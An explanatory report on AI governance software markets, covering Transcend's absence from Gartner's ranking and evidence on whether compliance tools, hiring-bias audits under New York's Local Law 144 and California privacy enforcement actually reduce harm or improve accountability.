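Transcend's products may not have matched Gartner's category in May 2026, the date of the market shown in the chart. Transcend released Policy Engine in beta that July and dates Rails to October, so Gartner could not have assessed either as a finished product. Before then, Transcend's AI products mainly controlled the use of personal data in training, deleted data, or helped privacy staff with their work. None of these gives a company one place to approve and enforce policy for all its AI systems.

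Transcend covers some of the 13 capabilities on Gartner's list. Its data inventory helps with data usage mapping, its assessments with compliance risk, and its logs with the audit trail. But the list also includes a registry of AI systems, risk scores that update as conditions change, and tracking of AI's business value, which Transcend's main AI products don't appear to offer. According to Airia's summary, Gartner has made a similar criticism of vendors from neighbouring markets in general, saying that most cover only parts of the AI lifecycle and can't enforce policy across all of it.

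Some vendors with a background in privacy software qualified, including OneTrust and Relyance AI, which QKS Group counts as a privacy vendor. Truyo (2026), one of the three Leaders, describes a product that combines an inventory of AI use and risk assessment with data privacy. These vendors had added tools for governing AI systems as a whole, while Transcend had focused more on the data.

Transcend's newer products may fit the market better, depending on how broadly analysts define it. Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* argues that governance and security are separate disciplines, and that inspecting live traffic belongs to security. Credo AI sells governance software, so it benefits from that division. Gartner defines the market more broadly, since it expects governance platforms to enforce policy at runtime and includes AI security among the market's four uses. Policy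 Engine and Rails would count towards Gartner's category, but they would not fill the gaps in registry and risk scoring.

Transcend may instead have missed an entry threshold, though Gartner's public summary doesn't give its entry requirements. Company size can't have been the deciding factor, because Microsoft and Securiti, now part of Veeam, are also absent. A minimum number of customers for the AI governance product is more plausible. If Gartner used a rule like IDC's, Transcend would have needed 25 customers for a unified AI governance platform. Transcend has not published a comparable number.

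Spotlight reports that Forrester left OneTrust out of its 2025 AI governance ranking because OneTrust's product was not complete enough and because it lacked "mindshare", meaning that Forrester's large clients did not mention it often enough. Only Spotlight gives this explanation, and Forrester doesn't appear to have published it openly. By the end of that year, Forrester was giving OneTrust top marks for most of the AI criteria in its privacy ranking, and in June 2026 OneTrust was one of Gartner's Visionaries. ModelOp also became one of Gartner's Visionaries after missing Forrester's market-presence threshold.

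Transcend may also have declined to take part, which Spotlight lists among the reasons vendors are absent from Forrester's ranking. Gartner may have given Transcend an honourable mention, though only Trustible appears to have announced one.

Transcend's poor match with Gartner's category is the best supported explanation for its absence from the ranking, because the release dates and the list of capabilities both support it. The poor match could also have caused Transcend to miss a threshold, since a company without a full AI governance platform would have few customers for one. The explanation fits BigID less well, because IDC praised its AI governance. If Gartner repeats the ranking in mid-2027, Policy Engine will have been available for about a year, so timing would be a less plausible reason for Transcend to be absent.

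## Whether compliance tools make AI safer or companies more accountable

Analysts' rankings compare compliance products with one another, but they don't show whether companies that buy one behave any better. A tool might help a company meet a legal duty, help outsiders establish who was responsible for a decision, or prevent harm, and a company can achieve one of these without the others. New York City, for example, requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit, but the law sets no limit on the bias an audit may reveal. An employer could publish an audit showing severe bias and still comply with that law while its software kept rejecting qualified people.

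### The case for the tools

A company can't control AI it doesn't know it has, and an inventory that depends on staff filling in forms misses whatever nobody reports. New York City's government has this problem because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes replacing such forms with software that detects undocumented AI from the data that running systems send out. That should find more than a questionnaire, though it would still miss an employee using a chatbot on a personal phone.

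Supporters also argue that an enforced rule is more useful than a written one. In Gartner's 2026 survey of AI leaders, 34% of organisations had well-defined AI policies but followed them only partly, according to Software Strategies Blog's *34% of enterprises govern AI with policies they only partly follow*. Another 22% had basic or ad hoc policies, and only 7% counted as recognised leaders in ethical AI. Software that blocks forbidden actions could help organisations follow their policies more fully, as long as agents can't bypass it. But if many of the 34% already owned a governance platform, the figure would be evidence against the tools.

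The third argument concerns records. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) states that when the agency investigated Honda, the company could not produce its contracts with the advertising firms that received its customers' data. A company with complete records can answer such a request, and a log that names the person responsible for each decision shows a regulator whom to question.

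### What Gartner's survey can't show

The best-known figure in favour of AI governance platforms comes from a Gartner survey of 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025. Gartner found that organisations with a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance than those without one. It didn't say in its announcement how it measured effectiveness.

A ratio of 3.4 could appear even if the platforms did nothing. Suppose that half of the 360 firms are mature, with experienced staff and support from management, and that 50% of these govern AI effectively. Only 5% of the immature firms do. Suppose also that 80% of the mature firms and 10% of the immature ones buy a platform that has no effect at all. The invented sample then looks like this (the fractions of a firm are averages):

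| | Mature firms | Immature firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 144 | 18 | 162 |
| Effective buyers | 72 | 0.9 | 72.9 (45%) |
| Non-buyers | 36 | 162 | 198 |
| Effective non-buyers | 18 | 8.1 | 26.1 (13%) |

Buyers are 3.4 times as likely as non-buyers to be effective (45% against 13%), but buying made no difference to any firm's effectiveness. Mature firms, which are more likely to be effective, make up 89% of buyers and only 18% of non-buyers, and this accounts for the whole gap.

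The example shows that readers can't use Gartner's number to tell a useful platform from a useless one, though it doesn't prove that real platforms are useless. A better study would compare firms of similar maturity, or follow firms before and after they bought a platform, alongside similar firms that didn't buy one.

Gartner's *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025) appears to draw on the same survey and has the same weakness. Organisations that bought third-party governance products were 1.9 times more likely to report higher value from generative AI, and organisations that extended generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely. But firms already getting value from AI have good reason to extend it, so the success may have come first. The respondents also reported on their own organisations, and business value is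 not the same as preventing harm.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 AI incidents from a public database. Companies' internal monitoring had caught only 24 of them, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had found the rest. For 87.5% of the incidents caught internally, public reports contained at least some evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires of providers, compared with 5.3% of the others.

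Part of that difference is circular, because the researchers used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring. They also warn that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in general, and that problems fixed quietly in-house probably never reach the database. The percentages also don't measure breaches of the Act, since many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted it in 2024. The study is reasonable evidence that when an AI failure becomes public, it is usually because an outsider noticed.

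### Symbolic compliance

The main criticism of compliance tools is that they encourage symbolic compliance, meaning policies, assessments and records that show attention to a law without achieving its purpose. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory behind this criticism by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. In her account, legislators write a vague rule, and companies' compliance staff work out what it means in practice. They create policies, training and complaint procedures, which other companies copy. Judges and regulators then accept those procedures as proof of compliance, often without checking whether discrimination has fallen. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it was supposed to control.

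*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied the theory to privacy, using product demonstrations and interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors' executives. It argued that people were mistaking toothless training, audits and paper trails for real adherence to the law. Software vendors contributed by overselling their products. Waldman's ProMarket article, *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, reported that almost 72% of vendors at some point presented their products as generally achieving GDPR compliance, though most products addressed two or three of its requirements at best. One vendor, which had 13 employees and no lawyers, claimed to make it easy to comply with "any data-related legislation".

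Waldman also complained that engineers were building their own interpretations of the law into products, where few people could see them. This applies to runtime enforcement too, because whoever writes a rule such as "California: allowed by default" is interpreting California law.

Waldman accepted that outside vendors can help companies, especially startups, do things they couldn't do alone. The research is better evidence of how vendors sell compliance than of what compliance achieves, since it didn't measure whether companies with more privacy software treated people's data any worse. It also predates AI governance platforms.

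### Studies of AI governance tools

Researchers have since started to test AI compliance tools directly. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 free tools that assess an AI system against the Act. One came from the European Commission and another from trail ML, the startup that Collibra bought in October. The researchers described six AI systems to the eight tools that use questionnaires and got 48 reports. The systems included CV-screening software, which is high-risk, and a program that reads employees' emotions, which the Act prohibits.

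The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but many never identified whether the user was a provider or a deployer, so they could list the wrong duties. The tools also covered data governance, cybersecurity and fundamental rights assessments less consistently than risk classification. Tao and colleagues concluded that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may create a "false sense of compliance".

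They left out paid services such as enterprise governance platforms, which might do better. *PASTA* (2026) points out that vendors typically keep the workings of these platforms confidential, so outsiders would find it hard to tell. There appears to be no public test of Transcend's AI controls or of OneTrust's or Credo AI's platforms.

An older review, *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), reached a similar verdict on 18 AI governance tools used by governments and multilateral organisations. The review, conducted for the World Privacy Forum, found that 38% of the tools contained "faulty fixes", according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. Some, for instance, included methods for measuring fairness or explaining a model's decisions that didn't work outside the setting they came from.

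### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best available test of compulsory AI audits. It applies to employers, which are usually deployers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". The law applies only if the software's output carries more weight than any other factor, overrules other conclusions or is the sole basis for a decision, so two employers could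 use the same program and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers probably withheld bad results. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because a published audit showing bias could help someone bring a discrimination case much more expensive than the city's fines, which could in theory reach $547,500 a year.

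The audits that employers did publish were often weak. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them from 44 reports. The main measure in each is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

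Missing data can make the impact ratio almost meaningless. Suppose the tool in this example also assessed 25 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125 and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.04. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. The figure was 28% if those applicants resembled the others.

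The law lets an auditor use test data when there is too little real data. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants. One auditor published "passed" verdicts even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An auditor that depends on employers for business has an obvious reason to be lenient, although these findings don't prove that this was the cause.

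Holistic AI, one of Transcend's competitors, produced 20% of the reports, as many as any other auditor. That share doesn't show that its audits had these faults, but Wright and colleagues found that its audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity.

Public enforcement didn't make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. The department has agreed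 to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the hiring tools where appropriate.

Governance software could remind an employer when its next audit is due and store the result, but it couldn't make the employer publish an unfavorable audit or admit that the law applies. Those failures came from how the city wrote and enforced the law, and better record-keeping inside companies wouldn't give outsiders any more information.

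### California's opt-out cases

California's privacy cases are closer to Transcend's business because they involve consent software that companies had already bought. Honda used a OneTrust tool to manage cookies on its websites. Visitors needed two steps to turn off advertising cookies but one to turn them back on, and California requires the more private choice to be at least as easy. The California Privacy Protection Agency fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025. Of that, $382,500 was for other failings, such as making people fill in eight fields on a web form to opt out, so at most $250,000 was for the cookie tool. The agency held Honda responsible, but its order does not establish whether the unequal choice came from OneTrust's standard design or Honda's settings.

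For 40 days in late 2023, the cookie banner on clothing retailer Todd Snyder's website vanished as soon as a visitor tried to use it, according to Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025). The same fault stopped the site from processing opt-out signals that visitors' browsers sent automatically. The California Privacy Protection Agency said the company had relied on outside privacy tools "without knowing their limitations or validating their operation". The agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) took effect on 1 May, and the fine was $345,178, according to Hunton's *California Privacy Protection Agency Fines Retailer $345,000*.

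Both companies had privacy software and still broke the law, according to the agency. The cases show that this regulator checks what happens when a visitor clicks, and that buying a tool is no defence. We can't tell from them how often such software fails, because companies whose tools work don't get fined.

California has also penalised companies for the kind of failure that Transcend says it can prevent. Disney agreed to pay the state $2.75 million over a "disjointed" system that only partly carried out people's opt-outs, according to Cooley's *A Tale as Old as 2020* (2026). Disney sent users of its television apps to other devices to opt out, knowing that this would not stop the apps from sharing data. The penalty was then the largest under the state's privacy act. In March 2026, the state's privacy agency fined PlayOn, a youth sports platform, $1.10 million for selling and sharing personal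 data without offering an effective opt-out, according to White & Case's *California Privacy Protection Agency issues $1.10 million fine*. Software that reliably passes each opt-out to every system would be valuable to companies like these.

Anyone who visited Todd Snyder's website could have noticed the broken banner, but an outsider would find it much harder to notice an AI agent using data without permission inside a company's systems. A regulator would probably need the company's logs, which makes good logs more important for agents than for cookies. The regulator would also have to compare those logs with what the systems did, to find any calls that bypassed the check.

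### What deployers' tools can't reach

None of these products makes the underlying AI model safer. A bank that rents a model from a developer can restrict which records the model sees and which actions it takes. It usually can't inspect the training data, change what the model learned, or find out how the model behaves inside the developer's own systems. Auditors hired by deployers face the same barrier. Wright and colleagues note that New York employers and their auditors typically couldn't access the training data or inner workings of the hiring tools. If a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, the bank can block that use in its own business, but other customers can still use the model that way.

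Outside evaluators who work inside a developer can get closer to these problems. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A company that buys Policy Engine or a OneTrust assessment normally decides who sees the results, unless a regulator or court demands them. Embedded evaluators also depend on the developer to let them in, but they can tell the public things that a deployer's software wouldn't record.

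Defenders of deployers' tools can reply that most everyday harm happens at the companies that deploy AI. For example, a retailer shares data that a customer asked it to protect, or an employer uses a biased score to reject an applicant. Nobody has a complete count of such harms, but the argument is plausible because deployers choose the data, the purpose and how much weight to give a model's answer. They can also stop using a model that produces unfair results, even if they can't repair it. The retailer Todd Snyder could have found the fault in its cookie banner by testing its own website, while an evaluator at an AI developer would have had no reason to look there.
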